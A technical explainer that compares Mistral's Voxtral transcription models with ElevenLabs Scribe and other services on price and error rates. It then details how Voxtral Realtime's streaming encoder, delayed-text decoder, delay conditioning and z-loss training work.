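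New models account for most of the change. In February only Scribe v2 scored below 2.9%, but in November nine entries scored 2.3% or less, including both of Mistral's new batch models. Of the 68 entries, 29 now rank ahead of V2. One of them is Scribe v3, which ElevenLabs released in November, according to the research firm Sacra. ElevenLabs advertises 27% fewer errors than Scribe v2, but the AA-WER score improved by only about half that, from 2.2% to 1.9%.

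### Was V2 a fifth of the price of Scribe v2?

Mini Transcribe V2 costs $0.18 an hour, so it would cost one-fifth as much as Scribe v2 only if ElevenLabs charged $0.90 an hour. ElevenLabs gave no price when it announced Scribe v2, but the prices it listed before and after Mistral's launch are all far below $0.90.

The earlier list, in ElevenLabs' *Speech to Text*, dates from October 2025 and covers Scribe v1. The price depended on the monthly plan:

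| Plan | Monthly fee | Hours included | Price per included hour | Price per extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starter | $5 | 12.5 | $0.40 | Not available |
| Creator | $22 | About 63 | $0.35 | $0.48 |
| Pro | $99 | 300 | $0.33 | $0.40 |
| Scale | $330 | 1,100 | $0.30 | $0.33 |
| Business | $1,320 | 6,000 | $0.22 | $0.22 |

If ElevenLabs kept these prices for Scribe v2, Mini Transcribe V2 cost 45% as much as Scribe v2 on the Starter plan and 82% as much on the Business plan. V2 cost more than a third as much as even Scribe's most expensive extra hours. Artificial Analysis' rule for subscriptions would require a comparison with the Creator plan, since the Starter plan can't cover 1,000 minutes. V2 cost about half as much as Scribe v2 on the Creator plan.

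Mistral's advertised ratio of one-fifth could hold for an ElevenLabs customer who paid for a plan and left most of it unused. Someone on the Starter plan who transcribed only five and a half hours a month would have paid about $0.90 an hour. But Mistral presented the ratio as a general comparison, which would be right only if ElevenLabs had roughly doubled its highest price for Scribe v2 and later cut it by more than three-quarters.

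By November the price gap had almost closed. Artificial Analysis listed Scribe v2 at $3.67 per 1,000 minutes, or $0.22 an hour. In mid-November, ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs* listed both Scribe v2 and Scribe v3 at $0.20 an hour on every plan, two cents more than Mini Transcribe V2.

VentureBeat reported the claim more broadly, as one-fifth of the price of "major competitors". That fits at least Google's Chirp 3, which cost $16 per 1,000 minutes in November, more than five times V2's price, and had an error rate of 4.3%. Most of the other large providers' prices were much closer to V2's.

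### The bill for 1,000 hours a month

A company that transcribes 1,000 hours (60,000 minutes) of English recordings a month would pay 60 times the price per 1,000 minutes. If people in the recordings speak at 150 words per minute, each hour contains 9,000 words, so V2's error rate of 3.6% means about 324 errors per hour.

| Service | Monthly bill | Errors per hour of audio |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | $100 | 180 |
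| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | $180 | 324 |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe | $180 | 405 |
| Scribe v2 | $220 | 198 |

Choosing V2 over Scribe v2 saves the company $40 a month but adds 126 errors to every hour of audio. If an employee takes five seconds to correct each error, the extra errors add more than ten minutes of work per hour of audio, or 175 hours a month. The wages for that work would far exceed the $40 saved. Price matters more when nobody corrects the transcripts, for example if the company only needs to search them for a topic, but MAI-Transcribe-2 is cheaper than V2 for that purpose.

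The calculation applies only to English and assumes that the company's recordings are about as difficult as Artificial Analysis' test audio. On FLEURS, V2's error rate ranged from 2.17% in Italian to 13.54% in Arabic, so in other languages the company could get far fewer or far more errors for the same price.

It also ignores speaker labels. If the company needs them, it has another reason to choose Scribe v2, which did better than V2 in Mistral's own October comparison.

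Extra features can also raise the bill. ElevenLabs charges $0.05 an hour for keyterm prompting, its equivalent of context biasing, and $0.07 an hour for transcript editing. At the $0.20 base price on ElevenLabs's own list, Scribe v2 with keyterms would cost $250 for 1,000 hours. Mistral advertised context biasing as a V2 feature and listed no separate charge for it. For a company with many product names to recognise, V2 would be $70 cheaper per 1,000 hours, compared with $20 at base prices.

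### Voxtral 3

Mistral released V2's successors on 20 October 2026 as part of Voxtral 3, which also includes speech synthesis and tools for building voice agents. Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 and Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 transcribe recordings, and a separate model, Voxtral Transcribe Realtime 3, handles live speech.

The Mini model has about four billion parameters and started from Ministral 3B, a small text model. The Small model started from the much larger Mistral Small 4. Mistral found that starting from a larger text model helped with the names of medications, places and well-known people, presumably because the larger model had already learned more of them. Developers can now supply a passage of background text as well as a list of terms, which could help with recordings full of unfamiliar names.

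Both models cover far more languages than V2's 13. At launch, Mistral listed 50, including all 24 official EU languages. In its technical post of 1 December, it listed 53, but only 22 official EU languages. Mistral's current list is worth checking for anyone who needs one of the smaller EU languages.

On AA-WER, the Small model scored 2.1% and the Mini model 2.2%. The Mini model made almost 40% fewer errors than V2. It also matched Scribe v2 in English, a result Mistral had claimed for V2 in February. In the example above, it would make 198 errors per hour of audio instead of 324. It was slower than V2, with a speed factor of 83, but still transcribed an hour of audio in about 43 seconds.

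For English, the Small model costs more, at $4 per 1,000 minutes, but its error rate is only 0.1 points lower than the Mini model's, or about nine fewer errors per hour of audio. The gap is wider across the 45 FLEURS languages in Mistral's October chart, where the Small model's error rate averaged 4.0 to 4.1% and the Mini model's averaged 4.5 to 4.6%, depending on whether the user specified the language. Scribe v2 averaged 4.9%, and GPT Transcribe averaged 5.6 to 6.3%. Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 tied with the Small model at less than half its price.

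These averages look better than V2's 5.90% over 13 languages, but some of the improvement comes from changes in scoring. Mistral now applies its own normalizer and scores Korean, one of V2's worst languages, by character.

Mistral has given two prices for the Mini model. The launch announcement listed it at $0.0035 per minute, a price Artificial Analysis still showed in late November. The December technical post listed it at $0.003, the same as V2. Mistral may have cut the price in between, or one of the figures may be a mistake. Transcribing 1,000 hours a month would cost $210 at the higher price and $180 at the lower one.

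## How Voxtral Realtime turns incoming sound into text

Like the first Voxtral models, Voxtral Realtime consists of an encoder, an adapter and a decoder, but its parts run continuously. Every 80 milliseconds, the encoder and adapter convert the newest sound into one vector, and the decoder produces one token, which is either a piece of text or a symbol meaning "wait".

Mistral's technical report, *Voxtral Realtime*, gives the dimensions of every part. Programmers have written their own software to run the open weights, and their code and notes fill in some details.

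### One second of speech

| Stage | Number per second | Sound covered by each step | Size of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio samples | 16,000 | 0.0625 ms | 1 number |
| Spectrogram columns | 100 | 10 ms | 128 numbers |
| Encoder outputs | 50 | 20 ms | 1,280 numbers |
| Decoder frames | 12.5 | 80 ms | 3,072 numbers |

Sound enters the model as 16,000 samples a second, each a single number. The software turns them into a spectrogram, the same kind of table that Whisper uses, with a new column every 160 samples. Each column has 128 frequency bands instead of 80.

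The columns overlap. Each one summarises 400 samples, or 25 milliseconds of sound, according to *VoxtralRealtime*, Hugging Face's documentation for its software library. The library's streaming example centres those 25 milliseconds on the column's position in time, so each column includes 12.5 milliseconds of later audio. The model uses no other later audio before the decoder, and this amount is too short to matter much.

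Whisper also adjusts each spectrogram to the loudest point in the clip, which a live system can't know in advance. Hugging Face lists a fixed maximum for Voxtral Realtime instead.

The encoder halves the number of steps from 100 to 50 a second, and the adapter reduces them to 12.5. The decoder, by far the largest part of the model, therefore runs only 12.5 times a second instead of 50. The amount of data grows, from 16,000 numbers for each second of sound to 38,400 when it reaches the decoder.

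### An encoder without access to later sound

The encoder is causal, meaning each output depends only on present and past sound, whereas Whisper's encoder also uses later sound.

Even a little lookahead in each layer would add up to a long delay. *Streaming Align-Refine for Non-autoregressive Deliberation* (2022) describes another speech model in which six layers each use two future frames, and so have to wait for 12 frames in total. Voxtral Realtime's encoder has 32 layers. If each used just one later output, the encoder would run 640 milliseconds behind the speaker, longer than the model's default delay of 480 milliseconds.

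Causality also saves computation. New sound could change every vector that Whisper has computed for the clip, so a live system has to recompute them all. Because Voxtral Realtime's earlier vectors never change, the software keeps the intermediate results and computes only four new encoder outputs for each frame. It also keeps the last four spectrogram columns, which the encoder's first layers need, so a recording that arrives in small pieces should produce the same vectors as one that arrives whole.

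The drawback is that the encoder can't use the end of a word to interpret its beginning. It produces the same vectors for the first sound whether the word turns out to be "hygiene" or "hijack". The decoder has to tell the words apart, which it can do because it has usually received the rest of the word before it writes anything.

Mistral trained this encoder from scratch instead of adapting Whisper's. It has 970 million parameters, about 50% more than Whisper's 640 million, although both encoders have 32 layers and produce vectors of 1,280 numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different moments, and a feed-forward part, which processes each moment separately. According to the settings on Hugging Face, the attention part works with 2,048 numbers where Whisper's uses 1,280, and the feed-forward part has three tables of weights where Whisper's has two. These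 two changes account for almost all the extra parameters.

The encoder also represents time differently from Whisper's. Whisper adds a fixed vector for each position in the clip and has only enough vectors for 30 seconds. Voxtral Realtime uses rotary position embedding, which rotates vectors by an angle that depends on their position. When attention compares two moments, the result then reflects how far apart they are rather than where they fall in a clip. Mistral says it chose its newer components for stable training and better accuracy, but rotary embedding also suits a stream with no fixed end.

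### The adapter and the decoder

The adapter joins four consecutive encoder outputs into one list of 5,120 numbers and reduces it to 3,072, the size the decoder uses. According to *Voxtral Realtime 4B Pure C Implementation*, by the programmer antirez, the adapter has two layers and only 25 million parameters. The first Voxtral models also joined encoder outputs in groups of four.

The decoder has 26 layers and 3.4 billion of the model's 4.4 billion parameters. Mistral initialized it from Ministral 3B, a text model, so its parameters already reflected a great deal about spelling and which words tend to follow one another. Mistral then had to train it to produce text at the right time.

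In the first Voxtral models, the decoder received all the audio vectors before it wrote the transcript. A live stream keeps arriving, so Voxtral Realtime puts the audio and the text on one timeline, with the text slightly later. Kyutai, a French research lab, developed this approach for its own speech models. *Streaming Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Delayed Streams Modeling* (Zeghidour, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a general method that produces speech recognition when the text is delayed and speech synthesis when the audio is delayed.

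At every frame, Voxtral Realtime goes through the same steps:

1. The adapter supplies a vector for the newest 80 milliseconds of sound.
2. The software looks up the vector for the token that the decoder produced in the previous frame.
3. It adds the two vectors, number by number.
4. The decoder processes the sum, together with its stored results from earlier frames, and produces exactly one token.

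In symbols, where a(t) is the audio vector at frame t, y(t) is the token and e is the table of token vectors:

x(t) = a(t) + e(y(t − 1))

y(t) = the decoder's choice, given x(1), x(2), ..., x(t)

vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, does this addition in one line of code. The decoder chooses among 131,072 tokens, including the wait symbol. It receives the user's delay setting as a separate signal.

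Each vector has 3,072 numbers, which leaves plenty of room for the model to learn to keep the sound and the text apart after their vectors are added. Adding the vectors keeps the sequence short, because each frame takes up one position in the decoder whether or not it contains text.

### A phrase, frame by frame

Suppose someone says "good hygiene", with "good" ending after 290 milliseconds and "hygiene" after 850, and the delay is set to 80 milliseconds. Zheng (2026), in *Look Less, Hear Better*, who trained the model further, gives the rule for when a word's text should begin:

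first frame of text = (end of the word / 80 ms, rounded up) + delay in frames

For "good", 290 / 80 is 3.6, which rounds up to 4. Adding one frame of delay gives frame 5. For "hygiene", 850 / 80 rounds up to 11, so the text begins in frame 12. In Voxtral Realtime, the first token is a word-start symbol, and the text follows it. If the vocabulary splits "hygiene" into "hyg" and "iene", the ideal output looks like this:

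| Frame | Sound received up to | Previous token | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 320 ms | wait | wait |
| 5 | 400 ms | wait | word start |
| 6 | 480 ms | word start | good |
| 7 | 560 ms | good | wait |
| 8 to 11 | 880 ms | wait | wait |
| 12 | 960 ms | wait | word start |
| 13 | 1,040 ms | word start | hyg |
| 14 | 1,120 ms | hyg | iene |
| 15 | 1,200 ms | iene | wait |

The decoder keeps receiving audio while it writes, so when it writes "good" in frame 6, it's already receiving the sound of "hygiene". By frame 12 it has received all of "hygiene" and at least one full frame after it, so it can tell the word from "hijack", which starts with the same sound.

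The table also shows that users wait longer than the delay setting. With a setting of 80 milliseconds, "good" appears 190 milliseconds after the speaker finishes it, and "hygiene" is complete only after 270. The extra time comes from rounding up to a whole frame, from the word-start symbol, and from each additional piece of a word.

Once the decoder has written "hyg", it can't change it. That token becomes part of its next input, so one wrong piece can lead to another. A longer delay reduces this risk because the decoder receives more sound before it writes each token.

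During silence, the decoder simply keeps producing wait symbols. The model therefore doesn't need a separate program to detect when someone is speaking.

### Keeping memory bounded on a long stream

The decoder needs its stored results from earlier frames to interpret the current one. Keeping all of them would make memory use grow for as long as the stream lasted. Voxtral Realtime therefore has a sliding window in both the encoder and the decoder. Each layer uses only a fixed number of recent positions, so the software can delete the results stored for older ones.

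The encoder's window is 750 outputs, which is 15 seconds of sound. The decoder's is 8,192 tokens:

8,192 × 0.08 seconds = 655 seconds, or about 11 minutes

By the time sound leaves the encoder's window, the decoder has already received the processed vectors for it, so that sound remains available to the decoder for much longer than 15 seconds.

In antirez's version, the decoder's stored results take up at most about 1.8 GB. Without a window, they would need about 10 GB after an hour and nearly 240 GB after a day. Mistral also reduced memory use by having the decoder's 32 attention heads, which each compare positions in their own way, share eight sets of stored results.

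A wait symbol takes up as much of the decoder's window as a word does, so the window covers 11 minutes of sound regardless of how much of it is speech. After an 11-minute break in a meeting, the window would contain only silence. When transcribing from a microphone, antirez's program removes silence before processing the sound, which should let the window cover a longer period.

Text that leaves the window stays in the transcript, but the decoder can no longer refer to it directly. If a speaker introduces "Siobhan" clearly at the start of a meeting and mumbles the name 20 minutes later, the decoder has to recognise and spell it without the earlier example. It might also lose information about the meeting's subject, which can help it recognise technical terms. A batch model with the whole recording in its input could still use both.

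Some older information may survive indirectly. In each layer, a position can draw on positions as far back as the edge of its window, and those may already carry information from earlier ones. In principle, information could carry forward this way across eight minutes of audio in the encoder's 32 layers and almost five hours in the decoder's 26. It is unclear how much survives in practice, but a name's exact spelling seems unlikely to last that long.

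Mistral's report has no test that isolates this effect. For its long English recordings, Mistral cut hour-long investor calls into ten-minute pieces. Ten minutes is 7,500 frames, so each piece fits in the decoder's window.

The software can also limit audio length. vLLM's guide to running the model, *mistralai/Voxtral-Mini-4B-Realtime-2602*, gives a default maximum of 131,072 tokens, or about 2.9 hours. antirez says decoder restarts are normal in long continuous streams and asks for more testing on very long audio.

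### Silence before the first word

Mistral found that the model works better with some silence before the recording, so the software adds silent audio to the start and fills the matching text positions with wait symbols. It can process this padding before anyone speaks, which keeps the padding from delaying the transcript.

| Test recordings | No silent frames | 16 silent frames | 32 silent frames |
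|---|---|---|---|
| Long English recordings | 10.98% | 7.93% | 7.73% |
| Short English recordings | 9.10% | 8.53% | 8.47% |
| FLEURS | 9.06% | 8.87% | 8.72% |
| Common Voice | 16.03% | 15.12% | 15.24% |

With 32 silent frames, or 2.56 seconds, the error rate on long English recordings fell from 10.98% to 7.73%, a reduction of about 30%. The first 16 frames provided almost all of the improvement. The other three averages fell by only 4% to 7%.

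The last column is identical to Mistral's main results for a delay of 480 milliseconds, so those results depend on the padding. vLLM adds the padding automatically, but custom software that leaves it out may make many more errors on long recordings.

Mistral suspects that the silent frames act as attention sinks. When a decoder layer combines information from earlier positions, it gives each one a weight, and the weights have to add up to one even if nothing earlier is useful. Language models often put the spare weight on the first few tokens. Silent frames could take it without distorting anything, whereas in an unpadded recording it would fall on real speech. Mistral leaves testing this hypothesis to others.

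Long recordings improved far more than short ones, which gives the hypothesis some support. If the padding only helped the model with the first few words, short recordings should have improved most, because those words make up more of their transcripts. But the average covers only four test sets, and a few unpadded recordings that went badly wrong could also explain much of the difference.

If the explanation is right, the benefit of the silent frames might fade in streams longer than 11 minutes, because the frames then leave the decoder's window. Mistral's tests would not show this, since the frames stay in the window throughout the ten-minute pieces of investor calls.

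### The limit of 12.5 tokens a second

Voxtral Realtime produces one token per frame, so it can never produce more than 12.5 tokens a second, or 750 a minute, however fast the computer is. Word-start symbols count towards this limit. *X2-Turn* (Fu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which extended the model to detect when a speaker has finished, notes that a word with its own word-start symbol takes at least two frames.

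Words that become due in the same frame share one word-start symbol. The real limit on speaking speed therefore lies somewhere between the two columns of this table, which divide 750 tokens by the number each word needs:

| Text tokens per word | Words per minute, one word-start symbol each | Words per minute, no word-start symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375 | 750 |
| 1.5 | 300 | 500 |
| 2 | 250 | 375 |
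| 3 | 188 | 250 |
| 4 | 150 | 188 |

These limits are an inference from the design, and Mistral hasn't published a test of them. Most English words need one or two tokens, so even someone speaking four words a second, or 240 a minute, should stay within the limit. Speakers are more likely to exceed it in a language whose words the vocabulary splits into three or four tokens. But people speaking languages with longer words usually say fewer of them per minute, which partly offsets the extra tokens.

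Going over the limit briefly may do little harm. Suppose someone reads a list so quickly that the text needs 15 tokens a second. After ten seconds, the decoder has had 125 frames to write 150 tokens. The sound is still in its window, so it could write the remaining 25 during a two-second pause. Without a pause, the transcript would fall further behind or lose words. Whether the model can catch up this way probably depends on how much fast speech Mistral used in training.

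Figures from similar models suggest that ordinary speech is well below the limit. *Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-based Streaming ASR* (Takagi, Washizaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller recogniser that also runs at 12.5 frames a second. It output no text in 66.89% of frames on English audiobooks and 74.70% on Japanese speech, which leaves about 4.1 and 3.2 text tokens a second. That model had no word-start symbols. At three words a second, adding one per word would raise the English figure to about seven. *FLM-Audio* (2025), which describes a conversational model, estimates three or four text tokens per second of speech.

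The evidence for Hindi is less clear. In *Human-1*, Singh, Dhir and colleagues (2026) adapted a conversational model to Hindi and found that about 75% of its text frames were empty, compared with about 65% reported for English. That would mean Hindi needs fewer tokens, but they had replaced the model's vocabulary with one made for Hindi, which they think explains the difference. Voxtral Realtime's vocabulary has to cover 13 languages, so it may split Hindi words into more pieces. Their recordings also had one speaker per channel, so many of the empty frames came while the other person was talking.

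Mistral's own FLEURS results, however, suggest that Hindi sentences read aloud fit within the limit, though people may speak much faster in conversation. At a delay of 2,400 milliseconds, Voxtral Realtime's error rate in Hindi was 10.73%, close to the 10.33% of Mini Transcribe V2. The limit is the same at every delay, so if it regularly made the model miss Hindi words, a longer delay wouldn't recover them.

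A later version of the design could free some frames by dropping the word-start symbol. When Takagi and colleagues removed it from their model, the error rate rose slightly in English, from 6.52% to 6.61%, and fell in Japanese, from 7.27% to 6.60%. Their language model had only 0.8 billion parameters before they added the speech components, so the result may not hold for Voxtral Realtime.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *X2Streaming-ASR*, removed the limit on tokens per frame. They started from Voxtral Realtime but placed audio and text one after the other instead of adding them together. After each 80-millisecond frame of sound, their model either waits or writes as many tokens as needed. This makes the workload less regular, because one frame may need several runs of the decoder and the next only one.

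### Transducers and chunks

Neural transducers, a common design for live speech recognition, also let a model write several tokens at one moment. At each step, a transducer produces either a piece of text, which leaves it on the same audio frame, or a "blank", which moves it to the next. *Streaming Align-Refine* gives the example of "hello world" as three pieces of text over five frames, which takes a transducer eight steps, three for text and five for blanks. In Voxtral Realtime, every output moves the model forward by one frame, so five frames allow only five tokens. The three pieces of text and two word-start symbols would use all five. In return, Mistral could build the recogniser around an ordinary language model such as Ministral 3B and use what it had already learned from text.

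A model can combine features of the two designs. Voxtral Realtime's wait symbol resembles a blank, but the decoder chooses between it and every word in the vocabulary in a single step. Takagi and colleagues took an idea from transducers and had their model predict whether to output a token before predicting which one. This lowered the error rate from 6.61% to 6.17% in English and from 6.60% to 6.45% in Japanese, compared with their other version without word-start symbols. The model still produced at most one token per frame.

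Feeding short chunks of audio to a batch model requires no new model, but it repeats a lot of work. Whisper-Streaming, for example, repeatedly runs Whisper on the last few seconds of sound and stitches the overlapping transcripts together, according to Kyutai. If it did this every second on the last ten seconds, Whisper would process each moment of speech ten times. Halving the interval to get text sooner would double that. Voxtral Realtime processes each frame once at any delay. Chunking can help accuracy, though, because each new run can use later sound to correct words from the previous one.

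## How Voxtral Realtime was trained to wait before writing

Voxtral Realtime outputs either a piece of text or the wait symbol in every 80-millisecond frame. Mistral trained it to choose between them using recordings labeled with one correct output for each frame. The idea comes from Delayed Streams Modeling, which Kyutai published in September 2025.

### Kyutai's delayed streams

In Delayed Streams Modeling, the text runs behind the audio by a fixed delay. With a delay of d frames, the model learns this probability:

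P(text for frame t, given the sound up to frame t + d and the earlier text)

Zeghidour and colleagues use a toy problem to explain why the delay is necessary. The input is a series of coin flips, and the correct output at each step depends on whether the current flip matches the next one. No model can do better than chance before it sees the next flip, so delaying the output by one step makes the problem trivial. Speech is more predictable than coin flips, but a model that has heard only the shared opening of "hijack" and "hygiene" faces the same difficulty. Some words, such as unfamiliar names, may stay ambiguous until much later in a conversation, too late for any practical delay to help.

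Kyutai trained its recogniser on 2.5 million hours of English and French audio, with transcripts and word times from a version of Whisper. It then trained the model further on about 28,000 hours from public datasets with more reliable transcripts. At a delay of 2.5 seconds, its English model averaged a 6.4% word error rate on eight test sets. A streaming version of Whisper large-v3 scored 9.4%, and the best batch model in the comparison scored 5.6%. One H100, a data-centre graphics processor, could run 400 live transcriptions at once.

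The approach's main weaknesses were few languages and poor accuracy at short delays. Kyutai released a 2.6-billion-parameter model that transcribes only English, at a delay of 2.5 seconds, and a 1-billion-parameter model that transcribes English and French at a delay of 500 milliseconds. On Mistral's short English recordings, the larger model had an error rate of 8.11% and the smaller one 12.26%. Voxtral Realtime had an error rate of 8.47% at a delay of 480 milliseconds, but it has more than four times as many parameters as Kyutai's smaller model, which may explain part of the difference.

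### Building the correct output

For each training example, Mistral needs the audio, the transcript and the time of each word. As in the "good hygiene" example, the output for each word begins at the time the word ends, rounded up to a whole frame, plus the delay.

Suppose someone says "in a minute", and the three words end after 190, 235 and 600 milliseconds. Dividing by 80 gives 2.4, 2.9 and 7.5, which round up to 3, 3 and 8. If each word is a single token, these are the correct outputs at delays of one frame and six frames:

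| Frame | Sound received up to | Output at 80 ms delay | Output at 480 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 240 ms | wait | wait |
| 4 | 320 ms | word start | wait |
| 5 | 400 ms | in | wait |
| 6 | 480 ms | a | wait |
| 7 to 8 | 640 ms | wait | wait |
| 9 | 720 ms | word start | word start |
| 10 | 800 ms | minute | in |
| 11 | 880 ms | wait | a |
| 12 to 13 | 1,040 ms | wait | wait |
| 14 | 1,120 ms | wait | word start |
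| 15 | 1,200 ms | wait | minute |

The two columns contain the same sequence, five frames apart. At the shorter delay, the decoder has to write "in" when the speaker is partway through "minute". At the longer delay, it receives the whole phrase before it writes anything.

Training penalises the model for writing the right token in the wrong frame, as well as for writing the wrong token. Writing "in" one frame early therefore counts against the model, even if the word was already clear. Zheng, who reproduced the method, considers this schedule too rigid and later trained the model to write sooner.

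When Zheng put the symbol that ends the transcript directly after the last word, the model tended to stop too soon and miss words. Adding six wait symbols before the end symbol prevented this.

Kyutai's placement rule counts the delay from the start of a word, while Mistral's counts it from the end. "Minute" lasts about 365 milliseconds here, so a 500-millisecond delay under Kyutai's rule would leave only about 135 milliseconds of sound after the word ends, whereas Mistral's 480-millisecond delay leaves the full 480. Kyutai's rule does make it easy to recover when each word began, by subtracting the delay from the time the word was written.

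The difference also affects the comparison between the two companies' models. At three or four words a second, a word lasts roughly 250 to 330 milliseconds, so Kyutai's 500-millisecond setting leaves about 200 milliseconds after a typical word ends. The closest setting in Mistral's results is 240 milliseconds, at which Voxtral Realtime had an error rate of 9.95% on short English recordings. That is still lower than the 12.26% for Kyutai's model, but the gap shrinks from 3.8 percentage points to 2.3.

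### Words that share a word-start symbol

In the example, "in" and "a" are both due in frame 4, so they share one word-start symbol. The decoder then writes them one after the other, as in ordinary text. Mistral started from the text model Ministral 3B, whose training text contained "in a" many times but never with a special symbol between the two words.

Mistral compared this grouping with a version that gave every word its own symbol. On three FLEURS languages, the grouped version learned much faster and ended with lower error rates, according to *Voxtral Realtime*. Mistral plots the results but doesn't state the size of the improvement.

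A large effect is a little surprising, because words in normal speech end three or four frames apart, so two should rarely fall due in the same frame, except for very short words such as "a". Mistral may also group words that fall due while the decoder is still writing an earlier one, which would happen much more often, especially with words that take several tokens. The report describes grouping only for words that share a frame.

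*FLM-Audio* supports Mistral's explanation that breaking up text harms a language model. It reports that splitting sentences into isolated words weakened the language ability of a conversational model with a similar layout. Grouping can only reduce this problem, though, because wait symbols still separate most words in Voxtral Realtime's output.

### Where the word times come from

Mistral writes that Voxtral Realtime learns when to produce text "without relying on forced alignments". Forced alignment uses a program to find when each word of a known transcript was spoken in a recording. Yet Mistral also writes in the same report that it built its training examples from audio, text and word-level timestamps.

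The claim is accurate for the finished model. A user supplies only sound, and the decoder determines in each frame whether to write, so no separate program has to locate the words first. But the claim is misleading at best for training, because the placement rule requires the end time of every word.

Most speech datasets give times for whole sentences at best, so developers usually generate word times automatically. Zheng used a forced aligner, as did Takagi and colleagues for their own delayed-streams models. Zeghidour and colleagues took times from Whisper's automatic transcripts. Where a dataset had a better transcript without word times, they matched it against Whisper's version to transfer the times. Mistral doesn't disclose its method. Instead of a forced aligner, it may have used a recogniser that produces timestamps. Its wording would then be literally true, but the model would still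 depend on an alignment made in advance.

Zeghidour and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation because it reduces the amount of high-quality data they can use. *RoboEgo System Card* (2025), which describes a model that listens and speaks at the same time, warns that word-level timestamps make data more expensive to prepare and let alignment errors carry over into training.

Such errors should matter most at short delays. If the timestamp for the end of a word is 200 milliseconds too early and the delay is 80 milliseconds, the word-start symbol appears in the correct output before the speaker has finished the word, so the model learns to guess. At a delay of 2,400 milliseconds, the same mistake would hardly matter, since the decoder would still have more than two seconds of sound after the word. Timestamps may also be less accurate in languages for which alignment tools have had less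 training data, though Mistral has published nothing that tests this.

### One model for every delay

The correct output for the same sound can depend on the delay. In frame 5 of the example, it is "in" at a delay of 80 milliseconds and "wait" at 480. Mistral trained one model on all the delays and gave the decoder the delay as an extra input. Training a separate model for each delay would also avoid the conflict, but it would be very expensive.

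During training, Mistral picked the delay at random from 1 to 30 frames (80 to 2,400 milliseconds), with each value equally likely. Only one pick in five was 480 milliseconds or less, and one in thirty was 80 milliseconds. Training one model for many delays doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. A model that Kyutai trained on random delays between 0.25 and 4 seconds made fewer errors than models it trained for a single delay each.

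Users can choose from 16 delay settings, fewer than the training range suggests. vLLM's guide to running the model, *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime 2602*, lists every multiple of 80 milliseconds up to 1,200, plus 2,400.

The delay enters the decoder through a method called adaptive RMS normalization. Each of the decoder's 26 layers has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Before each part, the layer normalises its vector by dividing every number by the vector's root mean square, which keeps the numbers at a typical size of about one. Mistral then adjusts the normalised vector according to the delay, but only before the feed-forward part:

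h = x + Attention(RMSNorm(x))

y = h + FeedForward(RMSNorm(h) ⊙ (1 + g(τ)))

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the vector that enters the layer, a list of 3,072 numbers.
- h is the vector after the attention part.
- y is the layer's output.
- τ is the delay.
- g(τ) is a list of 3,072 adjustments that depend only on the delay.
- ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number.

For example, the vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54, so normalising it gives about (0.85, 1.13), leaving aside the learned weights that usually follow. If g(τ) is (0.1, −0.5) for some delay, the layer multiplies these numbers by 1.1 and 0.5, which gives (0.93, 0.57). If g(τ) were zero everywhere, the layer would work like an ordinary one.

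To calculate g(τ), the software first turns the delay into a list of sines and cosines with different frequencies. vLLM's code for *Voxtral Realtime* measures the delay in frames, so the default of 480 milliseconds becomes 6. A small network then reduces the list to 32 numbers and expands it to 3,072.

One such network has about 197,000 weights (2 × 3,072 × 32). Mistral says the method adds five million parameters in total, about as many as 26 of these networks would have, so each layer probably has its own. Together they make up about 0.1% of the model.

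Mistral tested two other ways of supplying the delay. Kyutai's method adds a vector for the delay to the combined audio and text vector before the first layer. The other puts a special token for the delay in the text stream, but that token would eventually leave the decoder's window of about 11 minutes, so the software would have to keep repeating it. On three FLEURS languages, the two alternatives performed about equally well, but the model learned faster and reached a lower error rate with adaptive RMS normalization. As with word grouping, Mistral plots the error rates without giving exact figures.

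### The training run

The encoder and adapter began with random parameters, so the audio vectors they produced were meaningless at first. Training everything together from the start could have damaged the decoder by changing the useful parameters it took from Ministral 3B in response to noise.

Mistral avoided this with two phases:

| Phase | Share of training | Parts that change | Learning rate |
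|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder warm-up | 5% | Encoder and adapter | 0.0004 |
| Joint training | 95% | Whole model | 0.00006 |

In the warm-up, Mistral froze the decoder, so only about one billion of the 4.4 billion parameters could change. The encoder had to learn to produce vectors that the existing decoder could use. The learning rate, which controls the size of each change, was nearly seven times as high in this phase as in the second. A lower rate makes sense once the decoder can change, because large changes could undo what it has already learned.

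Each parameter update used a batch of 370 hours of audio. At 12.5 frames a second, that is about 16.7 million frames, each with one correct output.

### Why the model began to ignore the audio

During training, Mistral noticed that the decoder's output scores kept growing. In each frame, the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a score, also called a logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

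p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Z

Here z(i) is the score of token i, and Z, the normalizer, is the sum of exp(z) over all tokens. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do scores of 12, 11 and 10. Ordinary training rewards a high probability for the correct token, so it doesn't stop the scores from drifting upwards together.

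In Voxtral Realtime, the growing scores upset the balance between sound and text, whereas in many language models they would be mainly a problem of numerical stability. The decoder uses the same vector to calculate a token's score and to represent that token in the next input. As the scores grew, the text vectors grew too, while the audio vectors shrank.

The decoder receives only the sum of the audio and text vectors. If the text vector grows from a length of 1 to 10 while the audio vector shrinks from 1 to 0.5, the audio makes up only about 5% of their combined length. The model increasingly predicted the next token from the text it had already written and ignored the audio. If this had continued, it would have produced fluent sentences with little connection to what the speaker said.

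Mistral's solution was to add a penalty called z-loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (log Z)²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method dates from the training of Google's language model PaLM, according to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026). *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced the problem of runaway scores in small models and used a λ of 0.0001.

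For the scores 2, 1 and 0, log Z is 2.4 and its square is 5.8. For 12, 11 and 10, log Z is 12.4 and its square is 154. The second set gives the same probabilities, but its penalty is more than 26 times as large, so training pushes the scores back down. Mistral reports that the lengths of the audio and text vectors then stabilized. It does not compare error rates with and without the penalty.

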